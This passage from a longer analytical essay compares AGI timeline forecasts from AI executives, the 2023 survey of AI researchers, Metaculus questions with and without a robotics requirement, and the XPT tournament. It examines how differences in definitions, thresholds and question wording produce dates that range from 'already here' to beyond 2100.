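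The August interview also makes the conflict look smaller than Marcus suggests. Hassabis said then that AGI would possibly come at the lower end of the five to ten years, which means about 2030, the year he later named at Stanford. Spoken ranges are also rough. He gave five to ten years again in December, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Each time the range is repeated, the dates it implies move a few months later.

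The clearer change came in October 2026, when Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI was two to three years away. That range ends before either of the earlier five-to-ten-year ranges begins. He still defined AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that standard had not become easier to meet. As a test, he proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) instead gives 1901 as the cutoff and Einstein's 1905 discoveries as the goal. Both versions require the kind of originality Hassabis had described in January.

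Between August 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis's stated definition of AGI hardly changed, but the midpoint of his range moved from early 2033 to spring 2029. If he was already leaning towards 2030 in August 2025, the real shift was closer to a year. The steps in between are hard to reconstruct because, as the Free Press Journal notes, news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, and The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* summarises another interview with a different range.

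Hassabis explains his dates by saying he has been "updating nearer and nearer". At Stanford he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use software tools, had become useful that year, and that several things he had expected later had already come. This explains the dates better than Marcus's account does, but it is puzzling that Hassabis kept naming abilities AI still lacked. In January he had said that AI was nowhere near inventing a theory of physics, however many mathematical problems it solved. He also told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that nobody had yet solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. In April, according to Tom's Guide, he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved.

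Useful agents are good evidence that AI will soon do more office work, but much less direct evidence that it will soon match Einstein. Hassabis may believe that progress on office work brings progress towards Einstein's abilities, or his working idea of AGI may have shifted towards a very capable agent while the definition he gives in interviews stayed the same. His public remarks are consistent with either explanation.

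### Which gaps close

Different definitions of AGI explain some of the gaps between dates in the table. Huang's "already here" is the clearest case. Someone who expects Hassabis's AGI in 2029 could easily accept that an agent can already make a short-lived hit app. Huang's definition covers a narrower domain, since making an app is only one kind of work, and sets a lower threshold, since the agent doesn't have to keep its business alive.

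A similar gap exists inside Google. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate. Those early models were barely articulate, but they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, which is enough for AGI by his definition. Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The two could agree on everything today's models can do and still give dates several years apart. Both have a broad range of cognitive work in mind, but they set different thresholds for AGI.

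The same is true of Legg and Hassabis in the winter of 2025–26. Legg's headline date was 2028 and Hassabis's was 2031–36, but Hassabis was describing something much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expected in 2031–34. Matching the milestones removes nearly all of the gap between the two forecasters. Both of Legg's milestones cover cognitive work, so the three to six years between them come from raising the threshold.

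By October the comparison had reversed. Hassabis's new range started in 2028, so he and Legg appeared to agree. But Hassabis still required AGI to be able to rediscover relativity, and Legg's last published range for that level of ability was 2031–34. Their forecasts for that level differ by roughly two to five years. Some of that gap may be due to timing, because Legg's estimate for full AGI was ten months old by then and he may have changed it too.

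The gap between Amodei and Hassabis is harder to attribute to different definitions. In 2025 Amodei expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost all tasks by early 2028 at the latest, while Hassabis expected AI with all human cognitive abilities in 2030 or after. Both were talking mainly about cognitive work at a very high level, so a difference in domain can't account for much of the gap. Amodei's threshold may be somewhat lower, since "almost all" leaves room for an AI that never has an idea as original as Einstein's. The two may also simply have judged the technology differently. Fortune (2026) reported that leading figures in AI at Davos in January 2026 differed clearly on how close existing models were to replicating human intelligence.

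Marcus and Hassabis come closest to a controlled comparison. Marcus says he shares the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January, but he is sure AGI will not arrive this decade, while Hassabis now expects it by late 2029. The match isn't perfect, because the October definition leaves out physical intelligence, but including it would hardly narrow their disagreement. Marcus's objections concern cognitive abilities, and the two would still disagree about those if they stopped using the word AGI. According to R&D World, he argues that language models are flawed imitators that often fail outside what their training covered, and that the gains from making them bigger are shrinking.

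Legg said on the podcast that when people give him timelines of three, 15 or 20 years, he often finds that they are using different definitions. In some cases, he agrees with them about what will happen. His experience supports the idea that definitions cause much of the confusion, but he reported this agreement only in some cases, and he did not say that the differences were mainly about domain.

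Legg has also given dates decades apart for AGI and its practical use, so a gap that large doesn't require disagreement between forecasters. In March 2024, he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 but said its practical use was "decades away", according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). AI would first have to become cheaper, and its use in robotics would have to mature. Robotics is a difference in domain, while the cost of AI and its adoption by companies are matters of deployment, and Legg didn't separate their effects.

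The table gives little support to the idea that the dates differ because the speakers are predicting AI that can do different kinds of work. The clearest such difference among the broad definitions is physical work, which one of Hassabis's statements includes with no visible effect on the date. Differences in the threshold for AGI explain more, though some disagreement about progress remains. The table is a limited test because nearly all the speakers are forecasting cognitive work and all their dates fall before 2037. It can't show why other forecasters say 2050 or later.

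### Why these dates are weak evidence

The definitions are too vague to compare closely. Nobody has said how many tasks "almost any" leaves out, or who would decide whether an AI had produced a new genre of art. The dates are vague too. Legg gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, so that date is his median. Hassabis might mean that AGI is most likely to arrive in two to three years, or that he is nearly certain it will arrive then. Brockman called AGI within a couple of years "extremely clear", which suggests a probability well above 50%. If so, his median would be earlier than the date in the table.

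All five leaders also have a commercial interest in how soon people expect AGI. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies buy to pursue it, and when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. R&D World reports Marcus describing a trillion-dollar bet on the premise that AGI is close. At Stanford, Hassabis said that some of his peers were far too certain, and that some of what the public hears might have ulterior motives behind it, such as raising money. He has motives of his own, though not necessarily financial ones. According to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

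A commercial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, and it can't explain every early date. Legg published his 2028 forecast on a personal blog in 2009, when he had no AI company to promote. He co-founded DeepMind the following year, and in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the forecast.

The bigger weakness of the domain explanation is that each speaker picks their own milestone, which is the problem Cotra raised in her remark about milder definitions. Huang chose one that AI could already meet, and Hassabis chose one that would require a machine comparable to Einstein. Legg is the only speaker in the table who dated two milestones in the same interview.

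### "AGI 2027"

At least one prominent forecast does not define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ends his annual review of the field, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), with predictions for the year ahead. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists nine. One reads only "AGI 2027," while the other eight describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard adopting a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents.

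Benaich's team grades its predictions a year later, following its rule that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2025 it predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents as advertising spending on such agents reached $5 billion. Agents did begin to make purchases, but the team found no evidence that either figure had been reached and marked the prediction as a miss. "AGI 2027" cannot be checked this way because it doesn't specify a measurable result.

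Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), rates the AGI 2027 forecast the only one of the nine that nobody could grade. Lee notes that the only explanation given with it is that AI is advancing so fast that the team expects AGI in 2027. In its defence, Lee suggests that the forecast may be more of a declaration than a measurement, and that leaving AGI undefined could even be the honest option, because the choice of definition largely decides the date.

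Without a definition of AGI, however, the forecast can't be used to compare domains. On Huang's definition, "AGI 2027" had come true before Benaich published it. On Legg's minimal definition it is a little early, and on the definition the LEAP panel used, it is 23 years earlier than the median expert's forecast. Anyone calculating how much of the variance is explained by domain would have to guess which domain the forecast belongs to. Classifying it as software would place it among other early dates and make the domains look further apart, while classifying it as all human work would make it an extreme outlier and make forecasters within that domain look more divided.

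Another prediction on Benaich's list is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. This capability is much easier to identify. Lee doubts that everyone would agree on what counts as beating the humans, but the domain is plainly AI research, and a forecaster who expects this to happen in 2035 would know what they were disagreeing with.

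## The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The executives' dates all fall before 2037. AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave much later dates. They estimated a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025.

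These researchers answered questions about milestones chosen for them, unlike the executives, who chose their own. The survey team assigned many of the questions at random, so if two groups of researchers gave very different dates, the difference probably comes from the questions they were asked rather than from optimists picking easier milestones.

AI researchers' opinions have probably changed again since the 2023 survey. It followed a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and its forecast date for machines that can do every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey 14 months before. In July 2025 Katja Grace, the lead author, wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most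 recent large one.

### Who answered which questions

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It reached about 18,500 working addresses and offered $50 for taking part. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question made up 15% of those it reached. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts compares this response rate with 4% for another large survey of AI researchers.

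Researchers in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to respond. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. Having so few enthusiasts reduces one kind of bias, but it also means that many respondents were probably giving quick guesses.

Each respondent answered only some of the questions. They estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks from a list of 39, which produced about 250 estimates per task. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that, for the broad milestones, some people answered a question about all tasks (1,714 usable answers) and others answered one about all occupations (774). People in the occupations group first estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named a job that they expected to be among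 the last automated and estimated when that would happen.

A separate random draw assigned each respondent one of two question forms, which they kept throughout. Half said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (or 40 years in the question about all tasks).

### How thousands of answers became one date

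Either form of question gives three points on a curve that shows how a person's estimated chance rises over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's chance that the milestone arrives by year t, the combined forecast from n people is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published dates, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, are the years in which F(t) reaches 50%. They are often called medians, but neither is the middle researcher's answer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used the raw data to find that, among people who named a year for the 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for all tasks (2043) and 70 years for all occupations (2093).

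Averaging probabilities does at least stop a few extreme answers from dominating the average. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the mean number of years to a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000. Three answers of "never" among roughly 390 people would be enough to produce that mean.

Adamczewski found that opinion on automating all occupations was extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave a chance near zero and another gave a chance near 100%. The combined 50% chance around 2116 therefore comes more from averaging these two groups than from many researchers thinking the odds were even. Answers to the question about all tasks did not split this way.

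### Every task and every occupation

The question about tasks concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerned full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

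FAOL has come out much later in every wave of the survey:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is much smaller at the 10% probability level. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

Wesney's appeal to the 69-year gap fails if respondents took the questions literally, because both questions cover all human work. The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) divides that work into tasks, and the question on full automation of labor (FAOL) divides it into jobs. Sorting the answers by domain, with HLMI and FAOL in separate groups, would show a large effect of "domain" even though both groups cover the same work.

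It is also odd that the forecasts put FAOL later than HLMI. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards. The FAOL wording is, if anything, slightly looser, because it explicitly requires only that such machines "could be built".

### Why the occupations came out later

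Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. In the January preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested several reasons, two of which don't appear in the journal version.

One of those two would make the domain explanation partly right. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. If so, they were forecasting different domains even though the definitions covered the same ones.

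The jobs respondents named as likely to be among the last automated make this doubtful. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, where much of the work is physical, came third with 56. Respondents also expected the job of AI researcher to become automatable later than that of surgeon.

Forecasts for AI research also differ between task and occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2042 AI could run a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. For the whole job of AI researcher, the forecast reached 50% only after 2050. The two dates are consistent because the job involves more than writing papers, but physical work can hardly explain the later date.

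The other reason missing from the journal version is that respondents may have read FAOL as requiring companies to adopt the machines, even though the question explicitly excluded this. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment. If respondents did too, the gap would come from a difference in deployment.

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL might have allowed for wars or other disasters. In Adamczewski's figures, the combined chance of FAOL is 20% by 2051, when the chance of HLMI is just over 50%. For disruption alone to explain that gap, people would have had to see at least a 60% chance (1 − 0.2/0.5) that it would delay automation past 2051, which seems too high for disruption to be the main reason.

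The order of the questions may have mattered more. People who forecast FAOL had just thought about surgeons and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of one of the hardest jobs to automate, which would make it hard to read "all occupations" as "nearly all". People asked about "every task" without that preparation could easily overlook the last few tasks.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast for a 50% chance was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the wait with no change in the kind of work. If the HLMI group had something like 95% of tasks in mind and the FAOL group meant every job, the gap between their forecasts would mostly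 be a difference in threshold, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Are the answers simply inconsistent?

A more sceptical reading is that the researchers had no settled view and formed one from the question's wording. Grace and colleagues partly accept this, writing that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question have large effects, even the combined answers may not be an accurate guide.

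Respondents were randomly assigned to date either HLMI or FAOL. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody dated both, but the two groups should have held much the same views on average. Most of the people asked about HLMI would presumably have given later dates if they had been asked about FAOL.

Adamczewski combines the two questions. The median of everyone's curves gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes it harder for writers to pick the date they like, and Adamczewski found that the HLMI result had received far more coverage than the FAOL one. But the combined date is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and 2073 isn't obviously closer to what researchers believed than 2047 or 2116.

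Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because reaching human-level performance in all areas could take much longer than in a typical one.

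### Asking for a year or a probability

The form of the question changed the forecasts a lot, even when the milestone was the same. For HLMI, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2040 among people who named years and in 2057 among people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

The median answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same pattern. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median rose to 50% only when the question was about 40 years.

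The effect also appears for milestones narrower than HLMI. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent among those who gave probabilities put the chance at 50% by 2043. Among those who named years, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by then. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts.

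Two forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore publish HLMI dates 17 years apart because an interviewer asked one when HLMI would arrive and the other how likely it was by 2043. The gap would look like a disagreement about progress or, if one of them had also mentioned robots, like a difference in which domain they were forecasting.

### From Python code to house wiring

The forecasts for the 39 tasks are closer to a test of the domain explanation, because each task belongs to a fairly clear kind of work. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI labs could get a system to do it within a year if it chose to. The earliest forecast was for writing simple Python code, such as a program that sorts a list, and the latest was for solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

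Six tasks had a 50% date more than ten years away, and the preprint lists the number of years for each. For most of the others, the text reports only that the chance would reach at least 50% within five or ten years. The table shows an easier and a harder task from each of four domains.

| Domain | Easier task | 50% chance | Harder task | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Find and patch a security flaw in a widely used program | By 2033 |
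| AI research | Fine-tune an existing language model | By 2028 | Run a study and write a paper for a leading conference | 2042 |
| Physical work | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | By 2033 | Wire a new house | 2040 |
| Mathematics | Match the best entrants in the Putnam student competition | By 2033 | Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |

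For creative writing, The Decoder puts the forecast for a *New York Times* bestseller at around 2030.

Researchers expected AI to be able to do some kinds of work before others, with software early and the hardest mathematics late. But the dates also differ widely within a domain. The two tasks in AI research are at least 14 years apart, and the two in mathematics are at least 17 years apart. The tasks in each pair differ in difficulty, so knowing which domain a forecaster meant would leave much of the difference in dates unexplained.

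The researchers also departed from the usual order of domains. Wesney's table puts physical robotics after scientific discovery, but they expected AI to be able to wire a house two years before it could write a good machine-learning paper, and five years before it could routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Comparing a 2023 survey with a 2026 essay isn't quite fair, since views of what is hard for AI may have changed in between. Still, the difference is some evidence that forecasters wouldn't all fill in Wesney's table in the same way.

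Forecasts for particular tasks also changed less than those for the broad milestones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average date for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier, and 11 of the tasks moved later. Over the same 14 months, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Much of the shift in the milestone dates therefore didn't come from similar changes in the task forecasts. Some of it may have come from a change in how researchers imagined the remaining work.

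### Differences between tasks and between people

To test the domain explanation, we need to know how much respondents disagreed about the same task. For each task, the charts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* show the years in which the averaged curve rises from 25% to 75%. That interval mixes disagreement between respondents with each person's own uncertainty, so we can't use it to measure disagreement alone. For example, if two researchers both think a task has a 50% chance of becoming feasible in 2030 and a 50% chance of becoming feasible in 2050, they agree completely. If one is instead certain of 2030 and the other is certain of 2050, they disagree by 20 years, but the averaged curve is the same.

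Adamczewski does separate people's answers for the two broad milestones. These are the dates from respondents who named a year for a 50% chance:

| Milestone | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2030 | 2043 | 2073 |
| FAOL | 2043 | 2093 | 2223 |

Even among the middle 70% of respondents, the HLMI dates span 43 years. The 50% dates for the 39 tasks all fall between 2023 and 2050, a range of at most 27 years, and part of that range comes from differences in difficulty rather than domain. On these figures, individual researchers' dates for HLMI varied more than the group's dates for different tasks.

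This suggests that forecasters disagree even about the same domain, but HLMI is a poor stand-in for a single domain. It covers all work, so one respondent may have focused mainly on robots and another on original science. People also tend to disagree by more years about distant events, so the respondents' answers about simple Python code were probably much closer together.

Retail salesperson is a better example because it is a single occupation. Among respondents who gave probabilities, a quarter put the chance of automating it by 2043 below 30%, and another quarter put it above 90%. They were all asked about the same job and date in the same words. Some may have pictured a checkout and others a car dealership, but that seems unlikely to explain so wide a split.

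Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

The raw data that Grace and colleagues have released could show whether the same people gave early dates for everything, which the published figures can't. The people who gave dates for FAOL also gave dates for the same four jobs, in driving, surgery, sales and AI research. Their answers would show whether dates vary more between jobs or between people, and whether people who gave early dates for truck drivers did the same for AI researchers. Each respondent also dated four tasks, which would allow a similar test across more kinds of work, though different people dated different combinations of tasks.

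Nobody appears to have published a variance decomposition of these answers. Anyone doing so would have to analyse the two forms of question separately, or the 17-year effect of the wording would look like disagreement between respondents. They would also have to decide how to treat answers of "never", because a handful of answers at 100 million years would otherwise account for nearly all the variance.

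## The Metaculus AGI questions, with and without a robot

Both broad milestones in the 2023 survey included physical work, so the survey can't show how much later people expect AGI when the definition requires a robot. Two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, come closer to showing this. Anyone can enter a forecast, and the platform combines the entries into a community median. The first question (the "weak question") has been open since January 2020 and asks when a "weakly general" AI system will exist, with no physical skill required. The second (the "robot question") opened that August and asks about a "general" AI system, which must also be able to assemble a model car.

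### What each question requires

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists the weak question's criteria under an earlier title. Manifold, a prediction-market site, lists the robot question's criteria in its copy of that question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Skill | Weak question | Robot question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
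| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90% on a robust Winograd schema test | At least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many fields |
| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile among students on a full SAT mathematics section, read from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% on the interview-level coding problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer per problem |
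| Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the adversarial version, judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest based on the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve.

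Both questions require a single unified system rather than a bundle of specialised programs. Such a system could, for example, explain its answer to a test question or describe what it is doing as it plays a game or builds something. A credible statement from the developers can settle either question without a public demonstration.

### How much later the robot question comes out

| Date of reading | Weak question | Robot question | Gap |
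|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| About August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 3 months |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for 2022. Those for August 2025 come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The October pair comes from the page of the weak question, which Anthony (2020) wrote. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median for the robot question was still 2033 in February 2026. All these readings predate most of the AI progress of 2026, and both medians may have moved since.

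As a first estimate, adding a physical task makes the forecast date between five and six years later. This is about a quarter of the 22-year gap between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2050.

In 2020, the median for the robot question was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. It fell to 2040 by October 2022 and at one point stood at April 2030 on Metaculus, before moving about three years later. The median for the weak AGI question had less room to fall. It stood at October 2025 when a bet on the question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, opened on Manifold. When that month passed, the question was still open and the median had moved two years later.

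The gap has narrowed since 2022 mostly because the robot date moved seven or eight years earlier, while the weak date moved by about a year. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, but the gap could also have halved without anyone changing their mind about them. Language models improved greatly at conversation, exam questions and code over those years, and the robot question includes harder tests of all three.

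Forecasts for the robot question alone also cover a wide range. In August 2025, the middle half of the community's combined forecast spanned 14 years, from November 2027 to December 2041. As with the combined curves in the 2023 survey, only part of that range comes from disagreement between forecasters.

### What else is in the gap

The questions differ in several ways besides the robot. A machine could chat well enough to win the silver prize required by the weak question and still fail the robot question's two hours of hostile questioning. A typical college-educated person could easily complete the weak question's tests, whereas each of the robot question's tests need only be possible for some humans. So part of the five-to-six-year gap between the forecasts comes from the robot question's higher threshold.

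The video game has the opposite effect on the gap because only the weak question includes it. On Manifold, one bettor gave *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system rule as reasons for betting that weak AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025. If forecasters expect the game to be the last criterion met, the weak question's median is later than it would be for conversation, reasoning and mathematics alone, and the gap understates how much time the harder criteria add.

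There is also a problem with reading any such gap as the time a robot takes. Each question is settled only when the last of its criteria is met. If M is the date by which an AI can do everything else and R the date of the model car, adding the car delays the answer by

max(0, R − M)

Suppose two forecasters both expect a robot to be able to assemble the model car in 2032. The first expects the question's remaining requirements to be met by 2027, and the second by 2033. Adding the robot requirement delays the first forecaster's AGI date by five years and doesn't change the second's, although both expect the robot in the same year.

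Extra criteria can also make the median forecast later, even if they are no harder than the others. If two independent criteria each have a 50% chance of being met by 2033, the chance that both are met by then is 25%. Real criteria aren't independent, because a general advance in AI would help with several at once, so the effect is probably smaller.

The robot question requires only one successful assembly of a model car, with suitable robot hands supplied. Someone who expects that in 2030 could easily not expect robot plumbers until 2045. The gap of five to six years may therefore be much too low an estimate for physical work as a whole. It may also be too high for the model car alone, because the tougher tests account for some of it.

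People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, so some of the gap may also come from different people answering each question. In August 2025 the weak question had 1,674 forecasters and the robot question had 1,741, but they were not necessarily the same people.

### The same test, given to other forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting long-run risks and trying to persuade each other. For one question, participants forecast the date of an "advanced AI". The system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, show high competency on expert questions and on APPS coding problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. These criteria are roughly those of the Metaculus robot question, except that the video game replaces the model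 car task.

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Hadshar compares them with the Metaculus medians from the day they closed, so later news can't explain the differences.

| Forecasters | Robot required? | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | No | 2028 |
| Metaculus, robot question | Yes | 2040 |
| XPT experts in all fields | No | 2046 |
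| XPT experts on AI | No | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | No | 2060 |

The superforecasters were asked about an easier test, without the robot, but gave a date 20 years later than the Metaculus crowd did. If the forecasts differed because the tests required different capabilities, the superforecasters' date should have been earlier. The AI experts also gave a later date than the Metaculus crowd, by six years, though only nine of them answered.

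Nobody asked the Metaculus crowd about the tournament's exact test. Hadshar places its difficulty between that of the two Metaculus questions, which would put the crowd's answer between 2028 and 2040, or 20 to 32 years before the superforecasters'. The video game slightly complicates this ordering, because the tournament's test includes it and the robot question doesn't. But the crowd gave an even chance that AI would meet all the weak question's requirements, including the game, by 2028, so the game would be unlikely to push the crowd's answer past 2040.

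At that date, the medians for the two Metaculus questions were about 12 years apart. The crowd's median differed from the superforecasters' by at least 20 years. The tournament's two groups answered the same question, and their medians were 14 years apart.

One XPT team noticed that its question was easier than the Metaculus one. In a written summary quoted by Hadshar, the team accepted that Metaculus users would give the easier question an earlier date, but argued that those users were underestimating how hard it is for one AI to master several different tasks. The team therefore still disagreed with them about progress after allowing for the difference in definitions.

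The same summary describes a split within the team. A few members expected the advanced AI within a decade because of the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others pointed to some 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for obstacles. This is a fairly pure case of within-domain disagreement, because everyone was considering the same four criteria.

Months of discussion did not remove the disagreement about dates. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of forecasters' median dates fell by 38% among the superforecasters but rose by 35% among the AI experts. There were only nine experts, so one or two people changing their minds could produce a rise of that size.

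### The same people, given other definitions

The tournament also contains good evidence that definitions affect forecasts. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, many of the same people gave the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. The median superforecaster put the chance at 13%, although the superforecasters who answered the follow-up had earlier, as a group, given advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060. Among all the experts, the median fell from 50% by 2046 to 25% by 2070.

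ChatGPT came out during the follow-up, which, if anything, should have brought the dates closer. The change of definition explains the shift much better. The new definition added physical work, but it also raised the threshold from passing four tests to replacing workers fully and cheaply, so the shift can't be attributed entirely to the change in domain.

Some of these answers also varied with the form of the question. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that AGI will arise within 50 years, which means by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. People with a settled view of a milestone shouldn't change it that much when they are asked to respond to a statement instead of giving a number.

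The tournament's main AGI results are easy to confuse. Its superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060, though some summaries by others give their median as 2081. The later date is closer to their answers on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. They gave that a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100, and linear interpolation puts the 50% point at about 2077.

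### When a summary treats different tests as one

80,000 Hours lists forecasts from Metaculus, the XPT superforecasters and the forecasting group Samotsvety side by side. It describes the Metaculus definition as having four parts, including robotic manipulation, and marks the other two forecasts "Same definition as above," although neither of them required a robot.

For the XPT, 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048 (2047 in its table). The date and the number of forecasters both fit the XPT's question about advanced AI, which 32 to 34 superforecasters answered. They gave a 5% chance by 2035 and 50% by 2060, and a straight line between those points reaches 25% in about 2046. The reported date is therefore about right, but it should be labeled "advanced AI" instead of "AGI". Correcting the label makes the disagreement with Metaculus larger, because the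 superforecasters' later date is for the test without the robot.

Samotsvety, quoted by Hadshar, says AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts on various topics. This definition covers less than the Metaculus question because it has no model car, coding benchmark or video game, but its Turing test sets a higher threshold because the human opponent is much stronger.

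In January 2023 Samotsvety's forecasters gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which puts the median at about 2042. (80,000 Hours gives the 2030 figure as about 28%.) Metaculus users had given a similar date, 2040, for the robot question three months earlier, but the two groups may still have disagreed. If Samotsvety's forecasters thought a robot would take longer than the conversation, they would have given a date later than 2042 for the Metaculus question.

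An adversarial Turing test is also an odd measure of usefulness. A judge can identify the AI by anything inhuman, including answers that come too fast or show too much knowledge. An AI that can do most office work might therefore fail the test, and one that passes might be too expensive to employ.

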